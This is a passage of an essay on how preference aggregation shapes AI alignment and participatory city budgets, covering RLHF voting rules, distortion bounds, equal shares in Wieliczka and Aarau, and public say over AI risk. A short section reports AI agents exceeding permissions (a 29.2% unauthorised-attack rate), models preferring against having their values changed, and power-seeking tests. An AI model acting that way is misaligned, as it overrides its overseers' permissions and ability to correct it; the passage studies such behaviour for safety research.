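Small technical choices can change the voting rule. Many developers ask several people to compare the same two answers and record only which one the majority preferred. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting scores to these records gives the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. Under this rule, a 51% win counts as much as a 99% win. An and Du describe loss functions that researchers have designed to imitate particular voting rules, so a developer could choose the rule deliberately.

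A real scoring model also can't give every answer its own independent score, because it has to score answers that nobody has compared. It learns general patterns, so its scores can contradict even a unanimous preference. For example, a very simple model might score answers only by length. Everyone prefers a detailed 500-word answer to a 50-word one, but they also prefer the 50-word answer to a 60-word version with an insult added. The model learns from the larger difference in length that longer answers are better, so it scores the insulting version above the polite one. Real scoring models use far more information than length, but Halpern and colleagues review proofs that the same kind of failure can occur in richer models.

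### When the winner isn't the best answer

A vote between two answers may also pick the one that does people less good on average. Suppose 60% of people get 1 unit of value from answer A and none from answer B, while the other 40% get 10 units from B and none from A. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins by 60% to 40%. But A gives people an average of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units, while B gives them 0.4 × 10 = 4.

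Inconsistent choices can help here because people are less consistent when they hardly care, so their mistakes contain some information about how strongly they feel. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit and pick it only 73% of the time, while the other 40% prefer B by 10 units and almost always pick it. A's share of the vote falls from 60% to about 0.6 × 73% = 44%, so B wins.

But developers can't rely on this information. If the people with the weaker preference were slightly more consistent and picked A 88% of the time, A would win again with 53%. With the same consistency, A would also get 53% in a population where everyone preferred it by about 0.06 units. A developer who saw only the votes couldn't distinguish that population, for which A is the best answer, from the first one, for which B is far better. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem disappears only if the chance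 of choosing an answer rises in a straight line with the strength of the preference, which the standard formula doesn't assume.

If each person makes only one comparison, researchers can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences, since both divide 50–50. If each person makes two, researchers can see which choices go together. Under certain assumptions, this is enough to identify the kinds of people in the population and apply whichever rule the designer wants for combining their preferences, including one that protects the worst-served group. The time people take to choose may also show how strongly they feel.

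### How much value training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad these errors can get. They define a training method's distortion as the largest possible value of this ratio:

```
average value of the best possible model / average value of the trained model
```

A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best model. Choosing A in the example gives a ratio of 4 / 0.6, or about 6.7. The researchers assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that a number called β describes how consistently people choose. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, but this falls to 62% when the difference in value is only 0.1.

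When each person makes one comparison, every training method provably has a distortion of at least about β/2, where β measures how consistent people's choices are. At β = 5 this is roughly 2.5, so even the best method could leave people with only about 40% of the value they might have had. The bound rises as people become more consistent, because their mistakes then reveal less about how strongly they feel.

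For the standard method, the distortion is at least about β, or twice the best possible, and at most in proportion to β². These bounds assume that developers can change the model as much as they like. In practice they keep it close to the model they started with, partly because scores become unreliable for unfamiliar answers. The sizes of the scores then matter as well as their order, and the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the two answers in a comparison aren't drawn independently, for instance because developers tend to show people similar answers side by side, the distortion can be unbounded at any given β.

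In a newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, developers look for a model whose answers people would prefer at least half the time to those of any other model, rather than giving each answer a single score. When majority preferences form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the model can answer with a mixture of the competing answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method keeps the distortion at about β/2, regardless of how developers choose the comparisons or how close they keep the new model to the old one.

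This is a strong argument for Nash learning over the standard method, but Nash learning wouldn't solve the example. If 60% of people consistently pick A, no model can beat one that always answers A, so Nash learning would choose it. A better voting rule doesn't supply the missing information about how much people care.

These results describe worst cases, so they don't show that today's chatbots lose most of the value they could provide. The researchers also assume that everyone's values can be measured on the same scale and that the aim is the highest average, so a designer who put rights first would look for different failures.

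### Following a randomly chosen person

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study who gains and who loses from training on comparisons. They assume that each person judges answers by a weighted sum of features, much as Abia Alonso's participants judge actions by a weighted sum of values. They then summarise everything a model does by its "impact" on each feature:

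```
impact on a feature = average over questions of
    (amount in answer 1 − amount in answer 2) × (chance of choosing answer 1 − 1/2)

person's benefit = Σ person's weight on a feature × impact on that feature
```

For example, suppose the first answer is always one unit franker than the second, and the model picks it 80% of the time. Compared with choosing at random, the impact on frankness is 1 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.3. Someone who gives frankness a weight of 2 gains 0.6, and someone who dislikes it, with a weight of −1, loses 0.3.

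The researchers prove that training on everyone's pooled comparisons has the same average impact as a much simpler procedure, which picks one participant at random for each question and follows their choice. This holds if the questions used in training resemble those that users ask later. When people choose consistently and the same mix of people answers every question, the procedure is a lottery in which nobody can gain by lying.

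In the example with 60% and 40%, this procedure would choose A 60% of the time. That may seem to conflict with the finding that training works like the Borda rule, under which A simply wins. The difference depends on how hard developers push the model towards high scores. The usual formula multiplies each answer's original probability by a number that grows with its score:

```
new probability ∝ original probability × e^(strength × score)
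```

If A and B start out equally likely, a strength of 1 produces A 60% of the time, which matches people's choices. With a strength of 10, the same small difference in scores produces A 98% of the time. Optimisation can amplify the majority's view until others almost disappear, which Halpern and colleagues call "preference collapse".

| How the system answers | Share of A | Average value per person |
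|---|---|---|
| Always gives B | 0% | 4.0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 2.3 |
| Follows a randomly chosen person | 60% | 1.96 |
| Training with strength 10 | 98% | 0.66 |
| Always gives A | 100% | 0.6 |

Following a random person does worse than tossing a coin here. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when, as here, most people weakly prefer one thing and a few strongly prefer the opposite, following a random person can produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible benefit.

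They also looked for the pattern in four real datasets of people's choices about who should receive a kidney, where to send donated food, whom a self-driving car should save and which chatbot answer is better. The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. The worst case didn't arise in any of the four datasets, and following a random person lost only a limited share of the possible benefit. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but differed in how much they cared about them. In the other two datasets, people disagreed more about which features were good.

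However, the averages hid the fact that some participants in the chatbot data were worse off than they would have been with random answers. This was true under standard training, the random procedure and even the model with the highest total benefit.

The researchers therefore tested models with a floor, meaning a limit on how much any person could lose. A computer finds the model with the highest total benefit among those that keep everyone above the floor, which has the same effect as giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. With only one question, as in the example, a model that leaves nobody worse off than a coin toss has to toss a coin, so the average value falls from 4 to 2.3. Having many questions leaves more room for compromise. In the chatbot data the floors worked, but the average benefit fell as the floor rose, mostly because protecting the preferences of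 a small number of people greatly reduced the benefit to others.

This approach depends on describing people's preferences well. The researchers reduced the chatbot answers to 15 features and don't claim that 15 would be enough in practice. If the features leave out something a person cares about, the floor protects an inaccurate model of that person's preferences. They also acknowledge that whoever sets the floors and weights gains power, but point out that standard training already gives this power to whoever chooses the people who compare answers.

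### Training on a simulated citizens' assembly

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to change a model's values more directly. They had asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices were more consistent, as if the models ranked the outcomes on a single scale. Some of the rankings were alarming. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. The researchers proposed replacing such values with those of a citizens' assembly.

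The researchers simulated an assembly instead of convening a real one. For each question, they drew six profiles from US census data, including age, sex, ethnicity, occupation, income, marital status and state, and randomly labelled each one a Democrat or a Republican. A large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then played each of the six people and chose between two outcomes. The researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the share of votes for each outcome. If four of the six chose the first outcome, for example, the smaller model was trained to choose it about 67% of the time. They also penalised changes in how the smaller model processed ordinary text, so that it would keep its other abilities.

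They created 12,746 questions from 373 outcomes and used 80% of them for training. On the remaining 20%, training raised the smaller model's agreement with the simulated majority from 73.2% to 90.6%, eliminating about two-thirds of the disagreements. A comparison with simulated politicians suggested that the model had also become less politically biased.

The researchers describe this as evidence that the new values generalise well, but the main test was quite easy. Each outcome appeared in an average of about 68 questions, so almost every outcome in the test must also have appeared in training, paired with something else. A model that had learned roughly how the simulated citizens ranked those outcomes could do well without being able to predict their views on a new one. The change in political bias is better evidence of generalisation, although it also relies on simulated people.

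Another test asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and checked whether the model named the option it ranked highest. It did so 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. The researchers take this to mean that training mostly preserved the link between the model's values and its answers. But the link was already weak, so changing a small model's choices between two options may not change much of what it does.

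The simulation is a greater limitation. The six simulated people voted separately, without the deliberation that is the main purpose of a real assembly. The researchers also told the model not to assume that Democrats were far left or that Republicans were moderate. This instruction may have been meant to correct a bias in the model, but it also influenced the simulated public's views. The profiles included no independents, and their party labels were random even though party support varies by state, age and ethnicity.

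Six votes are also very few. If 60% of a population preferred one outcome, six voters drawn independently from it would have an 18% chance of choosing the other outcome and a 28% chance of a tie. More simulated voters would reduce this noise, but they wouldn't correct a mistake that the language model makes about every voter. The experiment shows that researchers can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target, but not that the target represents Americans. The researchers could have checked that by asking some real Americans the same questions.

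### What the studies measured

None of these studies tested whether combining people's values makes an AI system less likely to cause a catastrophe.

| Work | Source of the values | What the researchers measured | Catastrophic behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | About 1,000 Americans | Bias, political views, helpfulness, harmlessness, language and mathematics | Not measured |
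| OpenAI | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Agreement with the Model Spec | Not measured |
| Gölz and colleagues | Mathematical models of people | Average value in the worst case | Not measured |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | People's choices in four areas, including 2,387 people comparing chatbot answers | Calculated gains and losses for each person | Not measured |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Simulated Americans | Agreement, political bias and open-ended choices | Not reported for the retrained model |

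The harmlessness evaluations come closest, but they test a chatbot's answers to users, not what an AI agent does when it can break into a computer or hide its mistakes.

Mazeika and colleagues also measured two relevant tendencies in existing models. They scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and checked whether models preferred the outcomes with more power. More capable models generally ranked outcomes lower when that power relied on force, with some exceptions. The researchers also asked models about futures in which their own preferences had changed, and larger models showed stronger preferences against such changes. They caution that this doesn't show that current models resist retraining. They could have repeated both tests on the model they had trained towards the simulated assembly, but they reported only its agreement, political bias and open-ended choices.

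The fifth premise of the argument about catastrophe is that developers can make AI systems follow the combined values. This premise has some support for chatbots, because changing a constitution reduced bias, and training on simulated votes changed a model's choices between outcomes it had mostly seen before. The support is much weaker for agents that act on their own, which broke far simpler rules in the incidents of 2026.

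Researchers could test the premise more directly by training one copy of a model on the public's combined values and another on the developer's, then putting both in simulations where they could exceed their permissions. If the public's values reduced a rate of unauthorised attacks like GPT-6 Astra's 29.2% to 20%, about 350 runs of each model would probably be enough to detect the difference. The researchers could also order both models to help a small group seize power, the risk that combined values seem best suited to reduce. This would show whether a model trained on the public's values refuses more often than one that simply has a rule against helping with coups.

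## Using combined values in participatory budgets

Researchers have used real votes from Barcelona and Warsaw to test what happens when values help decide which projects a city funds.

Most participatory budgets follow the same steps, which Rey and Maly (2023) set out in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*. Residents propose projects, often at public meetings. The city drops those that aren't feasible or break the rules, and someone estimates what the rest would cost. Residents vote, and the city funds the winners and later reports on their progress. The city usually picks winners by going down the list from the most popular project, skipping any that cost more than the money left.

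### Who votes

Turnout is low almost everywhere. *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2004 UN report which found that 1% to 15% of the voting population normally takes part. In Paris, 137,622 people voted in 2023, the 6.5% of residents mentioned earlier. The City of Paris's *11ème édition du Budget Participatif* (2025) reports more than 142,000 for 2024, or about 6.7%. For 2025, the city's *Les lauréats 2025* reports 162,395 "votes". If each of those is one person, turnout rose to about 7.7%.

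Participation is lower in New York. The NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *3.2 Winning Ideas* reports that 131,527 people voted in 2025, and its *3.0 Voting* reports "over a hundred thousand" voters in 2026. Each figure is less than 2% of the city's population.

Low turnout matters mainly because the voters may not be a fair sample of everyone else. Abia Alonso and colleagues think voters are better off than average and that the results favour them. Paris says that €262 million of the €769 million its residents allocated in the first ten years went to working-class districts, so a small electorate doesn't always keep money away from poorer areas. But residents of those districts might have chosen different projects.

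Even voters reveal only part of what they want. Rey and Maly stress that a ballot isn't a record of someone's preferences, because people may vote tactically and may not have worked out what they prefer. Warsaw's 2023 ballot had 138 projects, and nobody can compare every combination that a budget could pay for. A model of residents' values might therefore add information about voters as well as non-voters.

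### Scoring projects by their values

Serramia and colleagues score each project with a weighted sum of how well it serves each value, much as Abia Alonso judges actions. They call this sum the project's alignment.

For example, pedestrianising a city centre helps the environment but makes it harder to get around by car. If the environment has a weight of 0.6 and mobility has a weight of 0.4, and the project scores 1 on the environment and −0.5 on mobility, its alignment is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4.

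A computer then looks for sets of projects that fit the budget and don't clash. (A city can't both pedestrianise a street and improve its traffic lanes.) Each set has two totals, its votes and its alignment. The researchers throw out any set if another is at least as good on both totals and better on one. They choose among the rest using one of two rules. The first picks the set with the highest Nash product, from the three-plan example, which is total votes multiplied by total alignment here. The second, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, picks the set whose two totals are closest to being the same percentage of their best possible values.

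The weights could come from a consensus value system, calculated at whatever p the city chose, but in both case studies they came from the city's spending. Serramia and colleagues assumed that a government that spends the most on schools values education the most. They argue this is legitimate because residents elected the government, so it represents the people who didn't vote on the projects.

Spending is a poor guide to values. Barcelona's spending gave weights of 0.195 for social welfare, 0.190 for equality and 0.181 for security, but only 0.012 for healthcare, slightly less than for sport. Catalonia's regional government runs most of the health service, so the city has little to pay for, and the low weight doesn't mean Barcelona cares less about health than sport. A value can also look important just because it is expensive to serve.

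### What the compromise cost in Barcelona and Warsaw

About 40,000 people took part in Barcelona's 2020–2023 process, which divided €30 million among ten districts. The researchers used Warsaw's 2021 votes from 18 districts and a separate city-wide budget. They recalculated the results afterwards, so neither city funded projects this way.

The table shows the average across budgets, with the lowest result in brackets.

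| | Share of the most votes possible | Share of the best alignment possible |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona, Nash product | 98.3% (96.8%) | 96.6% (90.5%) |
| Barcelona, Kalai–Smorodinsky | 96.7% (90.1%) | 97.3% (94.3%) |
| Warsaw, Nash product | 97.3% (95.3%) | 96.5% (92.6%) |
| Warsaw, Kalai–Smorodinsky | 96.7% (94.2%) | 96.7% (94.1%) |

The compromise usually gave up 2% to 3% of the votes. In Barcelona's Les Corts district, the most popular affordable set of projects had 8,241 votes, and both compromise rules chose a set with 7,977. Choosing by alignment alone would have given up far more votes. The set with the best alignment had 6,548 votes in Les Corts and 71.9% of the possible total in Warsaw's city-wide budget.

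Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that these losses are small partly because residents' votes and the city's spending reflected similar priorities. I suspect the way they measured success also contributed.

 Both totals rise with every extra project, so a set of many cheap projects tends to do well on votes and values alike.

In the Sants district, the city went down the list in order of votes and funded five projects, which had 12,961 votes in total. The second most popular, a sports ground, took €1.6 million of the district's €3.6 million. Maximising total votes without considering values would have left out the sports ground and funded 11 projects with about 21,500 votes. Including values through the Nash product changed only one project and lowered the total by 378 votes. Most of the improvement over the real result therefore came from fitting more projects into the budget, although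 the 2,890 people who voted for the sports ground might prefer the real result.

Values made only one change in Sants. The Nash product replaced a "superblock", a group of streets closed to through traffic, with a plan to pedestrianise a street, even though the superblock had 2,004 votes and the street plan had 1,626. The city had filed the superblock under ecology and the street plan under social welfare, which had a higher weight. The projects are similar, and an official could easily have given them the same label.

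The case studies used only scores of 0 and 1, so a small project in a category counted as much as a large one, and no project could count against a value. A project with two labels got credit for both. If a city used this method, residents would soon learn to describe a playground as serving equality, ecology and health, or to split one project into three. Serramia and colleagues assume that proposals are already as broad as they can sensibly be. This excludes splitting from their analysis, but residents could still try it.

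These results show that a city can balance votes against a set of weights without giving up much of either when the two mostly agree. They don't show that the compromise satisfies both participants and non-participants, as Abia Alonso and colleagues describe them, because nobody asked the non-participants anything. To test the use of combined values, researchers would have to collect the values of a random sample of residents, including people who don't vote, and repeat the calculation with weights based on those values.

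### Changing only the voting rule

Participatory budgets can be unfair even when everyone votes. Suppose a town has a budget of 100 and ten voters. Six of them approve three playgrounds, which cost 30 each, and the other four approve a library, which costs 40. If the town funds projects by vote count, it buys the three playgrounds for 90 and can't afford the library, so six voters get everything they approved and the other four get nothing.

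The Method of Equal Shares fixes this without asking anyone about their values. Kraiczy, Robinson and Elkind (2025) explain in *Streamlining Equal Shares* that the method divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it out of their shares. Here each voter gets 10. The six pay 5 each for the first playground and 5 each for the second, which uses up their money. The four pay 10 each for the library. The town spends all 100, and every voter gets a project they support.

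If all members of a group approve the same set of projects and their combined shares would cover its cost, the basic form of the method guarantees that at least one of them approves at least as many funded projects as the set contains. The guarantee doesn't extend to every member, but funding projects by vote count doesn't provide even this much.

The value-based method would help the four library supporters only if the town's values happened to favour libraries. Suppose playgrounds serve family life and the library serves learning. Three playgrounds have 18 votes in total, while two playgrounds and the library have 16.

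| Weights | Three playgrounds | Two playgrounds and the library |
|---|---|---|
| Family life 0.3, learning 0.7 | 18 × 0.9 = 16.2 | 16 × 1.3 = 20.8 |
| Family life 0.5, learning 0.5 | 18 × 1.5 = 27 | 16 × 1.5 = 24 |
| Family life 0.7, learning 0.3 | 18 × 2.1 = 37.8 | 16 × 1.7 = 27.2 |

With equal weights, maximizing the Nash product selects the playgrounds, and the minority still gets nothing. The Method of Equal Shares protects the minority regardless of what the rest of the town thinks of libraries.

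But equal shares protects only people who vote. If the four library supporters don't vote, the town divides the 100 among the other six, who can easily afford all three playgrounds. A city worried about minorities among its voters should change the voting rule, but that won't help people who never vote much.

### Wieliczka and Aarau

In April 2023, Wieliczka, a town in southern Poland, became the first place to use equal shares. It had 1 million złoty (about €220,000) for environmental projects. After 6,586 people voted, it funded 30 of the 64 projects. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) compares this result with what the same ballots would have produced under the usual rule. Under equal shares, 18% of voters got nothing they had voted for, compared with 28% under the usual rule. The usual rule would also have left the south of the municipality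 without a project.

The team that did this analysis includes developers of the method, and it assumes that residents would have voted the same way under either rule. The calculation is simple enough for others to check, though, and the team published a technical report to help them do so.

Wieliczka also ran into the method's main practical problem, which is unspent money. Each voter's equal share was about 151 złoty, but much of the budget would have gone unspent because it belonged to people whose projects had too few supporters to afford them. The usual remedy is to rerun the calculation as if everyone had slightly more money, raising the amount until the winning projects would cost more than the real budget. In Wieliczka the assumed share reached 313 złoty, and the winning projects cost 995,079 złoty.

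This procedure can leave most of the budget unspent. Kraiczy and colleagues found a real election in which it stopped with less than 15% of the money spent, because the next increase in the shares would have selected an asphalt project that the town couldn't afford. Increasing the shares further would have replaced the asphalt with gravel and spent 60%. They propose a variant that checks every point at which the result could change.

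One project in Wieliczka lost because it cost 50,000 złoty and its supporters had only 49,998 left. Another, a nature trail, lost because 43% of its supporters had also voted for a more popular project and had already paid towards it. Those people might have done better by leaving the popular project off their ballots, letting others pay for it, and saving their money for the trail. Equal shares therefore gives voters a new reason to misreport what they want, although to benefit they would need a good idea of which projects would win.

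Aarau, in Switzerland, used the method two months later to spend 50,000 francs. Residents proposed 161 ideas, and the city put 33 to a vote. Each voter spread ten points over at least three projects. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), who helped design the process, report in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* that 17 projects won and that 7 would have won under the usual rule. The third most popular project, a "wild bees' paradise", lost because it would have taken 40% of the budget. By the end of 2024, residents had carried out 9 of the 17 projects, and 5 had extensions. The other 3 had failed, mainly because of cost or feasibility.

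Pournaras and colleagues also surveyed people before and after the vote. Among those they could match, the share who thought equal shares was the fairer method rose from 45% to 89%, and even supporters of the bee project tended to prefer it. I trust the direction of that change more than its size, because people judged an invented example in the first survey and real projects in the second, and only 808 of the original 3,592 respondents answered both. In the second survey, just 53% said they understood how the method picks winners, and 41% thought it was fair that popular projects can have trouble getting funded.

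Equal shares doesn't seem to have solved the turnout problem. Of the 1,703 voters, 1,330 were from Aarau. That is about 6% of its population, close to the figure for Paris. As a share of population, turnout was still far higher than in Zurich, where 1,804 people voted in a similar process under the usual rule in 2021. But Zurich is about 19 times as large, and Aarau sent its residents invitations and ran a publicity campaign, so the voting rule may have had little to do with the difference.

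Świecie, another Polish town, had a similar result in 2023. Equal shares funded 17 of 22 projects instead of 9, and again a popular but expensive project lost. Kraiczy and colleagues list Winterthur in Switzerland and Assen in the Netherlands among the other places that have used it. When Pournaras and colleagues recalculated 38 older votes, equal shares still represented voters better, but the gain was smaller than in Aarau. Part of Aarau's success probably came from residents proposing cheaper projects because they knew how the city would choose.

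### Overriding the people who took part

The main objection to using values is that it overrides people who voted in favor of people who didn't. In the playground example, suppose the four library supporters stay at home, but a survey of the whole town gives learning a weight of 0.8 and family life 0.2. Three playgrounds now score 18 × 0.6 = 10.8, while two playgrounds and the library score 12 × 1.2 = 14.4. The town would build a library that nobody had voted for, and the six voters would lose a playground.

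Equal shares also turns down popular projects, such as the bee project, but it relies only on voters' ballots. Using values adds an official estimate of what other people care about. Pournaras and colleagues warn against overriding people's preferences to pursue goals those people may never have agreed to, which they consider a serious risk when governments start to use AI in decisions.

Non-voters also pay for the projects and have to live with them. Not voting doesn't mean that they have no view or are happy to leave the decision to others. In Aarau, 296 people answered the surveys but didn't vote. The most common reason they gave was lack of time (17%), followed by forgetting (13%), and only 8% said the projects didn't appeal to them. People who fill in surveys are probably more interested than most non-voters, but these answers don't suggest that they agreed to let others decide. Elected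 councils also spend money on behalf of people who didn't vote, and hardly anyone thinks councils should ignore those people's interests.

That is a good reply, but it may prove too much. The ordinary Nash product treats votes and values as equal partners, whatever the turnout. If non-voters should count as much as voters, their influence ought to depend on how many of them there are. Serramia and colleagues suggest trying an unequal version of the Nash product, and a city could base it on turnout:

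```
score = (total votes)^turnout × (total alignment)^(1 − turnout)
```

About 2.5% of Barcelona's residents took part in its process. At that participation rate, the formula would choose the best-aligned of the four sets the researchers describe for Sants, which gives up 14% of the votes. The votes would hardly matter, and it would be difficult to explain to residents why they should vote.

The case for overriding votes also depends on how accurately a city can estimate its residents' values. Aarau's first survey reached more than twice as many people as its vote did, so surveys can bring in people who don't vote. But the respondents chose whether to answer, and they may have had the same free time and interest in politics as the voters. If a city estimates these values from a survey that mostly wealthier people answer, it will add the same bias to the result a second time.

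Cities can act on values without overriding anyone's vote by setting rules before the vote. Montréal required every proposal in its latest round to concern youth, equity or safety, according to the City of Montréal's *Montréal's participatory budget* (2025). Barcelona divides its €30 million among the districts using criteria such as income and population, according to the Barcelona City Council's *Nearly 30,000 people take part in the prioritisation stage*. Residents know these rules when they vote, and the most popular projects can still win within them. A consensus value system could help a city choose its themes or divide its money, which seems better than using it to change the result afterwards.

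### Consent, publication and appeal

A city that still wants to adjust the result should get consent first. A referendum among participatory budget voters would have the same turnout problem, so the elected council should decide, or the city should put the question on a general election ballot. As with any aggregation rule, the council should fix the values, their weights and the formula in advance, in this case before anyone submits a project. The city should also state plainly on the ballot that a project with fewer votes may win.

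The city should then publish two lists of winners, one with values and one without, along with each project's scores and the number of votes lost to the adjustment. Wieliczka offers a good model for explaining individual results. Flis and colleagues showed, for several losing projects there, roughly how much of their supporters' money had gone to other projects. In Sants, the city could similarly explain that the superblock lost to a street with 378 fewer votes because the city ranks social welfare above ecology and had put the two projects in different categories. Residents could then decide whether they found that convincing.

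If a city scores projects by residents' values, residents would need a way to challenge both the scores and the city's estimate of those values. Some cities already let people appeal when officials vet their projects, and the City of Poznań's evaluation of its 2026 budget has a section on this stage. A city could hear appeals about scores at the same point, before voting starts, so that a successful appeal wouldn't take money from a project that had already won. Someone other than the officials who assigned the scores should decide these appeals, which could correct only a project's scores. To challenge the estimate of what residents value, people would need access to the survey data and the right to ask for a new estimate. Non-voters would need that right too, since the city would be claiming to speak for them.

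## Giving the public a say over AI risk

Launching an AI system that might kill everyone would endanger people who had no part in the decision. Some researchers therefore think the public should decide which risks from AI to accept. Combining people's values would then serve both purposes, because the public would take part in the decision in order to make a catastrophe less likely.

### Whose values define the danger

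Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a narrow group's values have shaped the study of existential risk. Their chapter updates a paper they published in 2021, when both worked at institutes that study such risks. They trace the field to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs: that humans becoming something more than human has great value, that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that effects on the distant future can matter more than anything else.

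These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. Under Nick Bostrom's early definitions, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches "technological maturity". A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would reject this, though they say researchers have done few surveys on it.

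The beliefs also affect priorities. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10^16 people could live in the future even if humanity never leaves Earth. If a project would cut the chance of extinction by one in a million, someone who counts all those future people expects it to save 10 billion lives, while someone who counts only the roughly 8 billion people alive now expects it to save about 8,000. They agree about the odds, but because their values differ, the project is over a million times more important to the first person than to the second.

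Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view can be correct, but they object to letting a small group act on it for everyone. They give three reasons for democratic judgement. First, humanity's future is a shared project, so anyone who wants to exclude people's views needs a strong argument. Second, they claim that diverse groups make better decisions, citing a mathematical model in which a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a group whose members are individually more able. Third, voters would block extreme measures because they would be among the victims. Cremer and Kemp also worry that governments will use the fear of extinction to justify emergency powers, as the nuclear threat helped justify letting a US president order a nuclear attack without anyone else's approval.

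The argument about better decisions seems the weakest of the three when applied to AI. In the model, the problem-solvers can recognise a better solution once somebody finds it. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction that way, and if most people share the same mistake, including more people won't correct it. The argument about voters protecting themselves is more convincing, but it covers only the people who vote.

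A commenter on Cremer's *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a post about the paper's reception, complained that the paper asserted more than it argued and never mentioned how hard it is to include future generations in a democratic process. That omission is serious. Suppose advanced AI offers a cure for most diseases along with a small chance of extinction. An elderly voter might reasonably take that gamble for herself, but people who haven't been born could lose everything and can't vote against it.

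Cremer also wrote that some senior researchers had tried to block the paper because they feared offending the field's funders. Several funders replied that they would not hold such criticism against anyone. Her account can't show how common the fear was, but a field that depends on a few donors has reason to check whether the donors' values are shaping its conclusions.

Another reply is that democracies sometimes get better results by keeping decisions away from voters. Many let an independent central bank set interest rates, for example. But in some of these countries the elected government chooses the inflation target and the bank works out how to reach it. Decisions about AI could work the same way, with the public choosing how much risk is acceptable and experts estimating how much there is.

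### Separating values from forecasts

Cremer and Kemp similarly recommend that researchers study how likely a catastrophe is separately from how bad it would be. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century shows why. Journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction, but it also covers futures in which people survive but humanity permanently loses its potential. Anyone with a different idea of humanity's potential should arrive at a different number, even if they agree with Ord about what will happen.

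*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* divides the work in a similar way. It considers assemblies exceptionally well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values. These judgments don't usually require diagnosing an urgent technical problem, so members can take their time.

A simple vote on whether to launch an AI system combines two questions, how likely a disaster is and how much risk is acceptable. One person may vote no because she thinks a disaster is likely. Another may think it very unlikely but refuse to take even that chance. Better evidence that the system is safe might change the first vote but not the second, and an official who sees only the total can't tell how many votes are of each kind.

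### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Even a unanimous vote can mislead. Suppose two allied countries are deciding whether to launch a powerful AI system together. In state A, the system serves the first country's interests, and in state B it serves the second's. Each country gains 10 points if the system serves it and loses 30 if the system serves its ally. Each is 90% sure the system will serve it.

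| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Result in state A | +10 | −30 |
| Result in state B | −30 | +10 |
| Expected result at its own odds | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +6 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = +6 |
| Expected result at 50–50 odds | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 |

Both countries approve the launch because their differing forecasts lead each to expect a gain of 6 points. If they pooled their forecasts and gave each state a 50% chance, both would expect to lose 10 points. No other shared forecast would lead both to expect a gain, because country 1 gains on average only if the chance of state A is above 75%, and country 2 only if it is below 25%.

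The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues against the rule that society should prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, gives a starker case, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

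Mongin doesn't conclude that the organisation should refuse to build the bridge. People agree for conflicting reasons, so their agreement doesn't establish whether it should. He also shows that, in the standard theory of rational choice, if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are always gambles that both will accept for conflicting reasons.

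A related theorem limits what any official can do about this. Suppose she wants one consistent set of odds and values for the whole group and also wants to follow the group whenever it is unanimous. Under some technical conditions, she can do both only if her odds or her values are the same as one member's. For example, an official who used 50–50 odds for the two countries would have to reject a launch that both want.

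False agreement can also block something useful. If each country stood to lose 10 points in one state and gain 30 in the other, and each was 90% sure of the state in which it would lose, both would expect to lose 6 points and refuse. At 50–50 odds, both would expect to gain 10. When extinction is possible, though, a mistaken refusal is usually less serious than a mistaken launch, because people can reconsider a refusal.

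Averaging everyone's forecasts isn't a complete answer. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn that contains only a few white ones, look at it in secret and put it back. Suppose 10% of the balls are white and both people draw one. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other also drew white, so both answer 10%, and the average is also 10%. But an observer who understands their reasoning can work out from the two low answers that both balls were white, so the right answer is 100%.

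Something similar could happen if two AI companies each saw a rare warning sign and assumed that no other company had. In Mongin's example, the problem disappears once the two people hear each other's answers and revise their own. Forecasters should therefore share their evidence before anyone averages their estimates.

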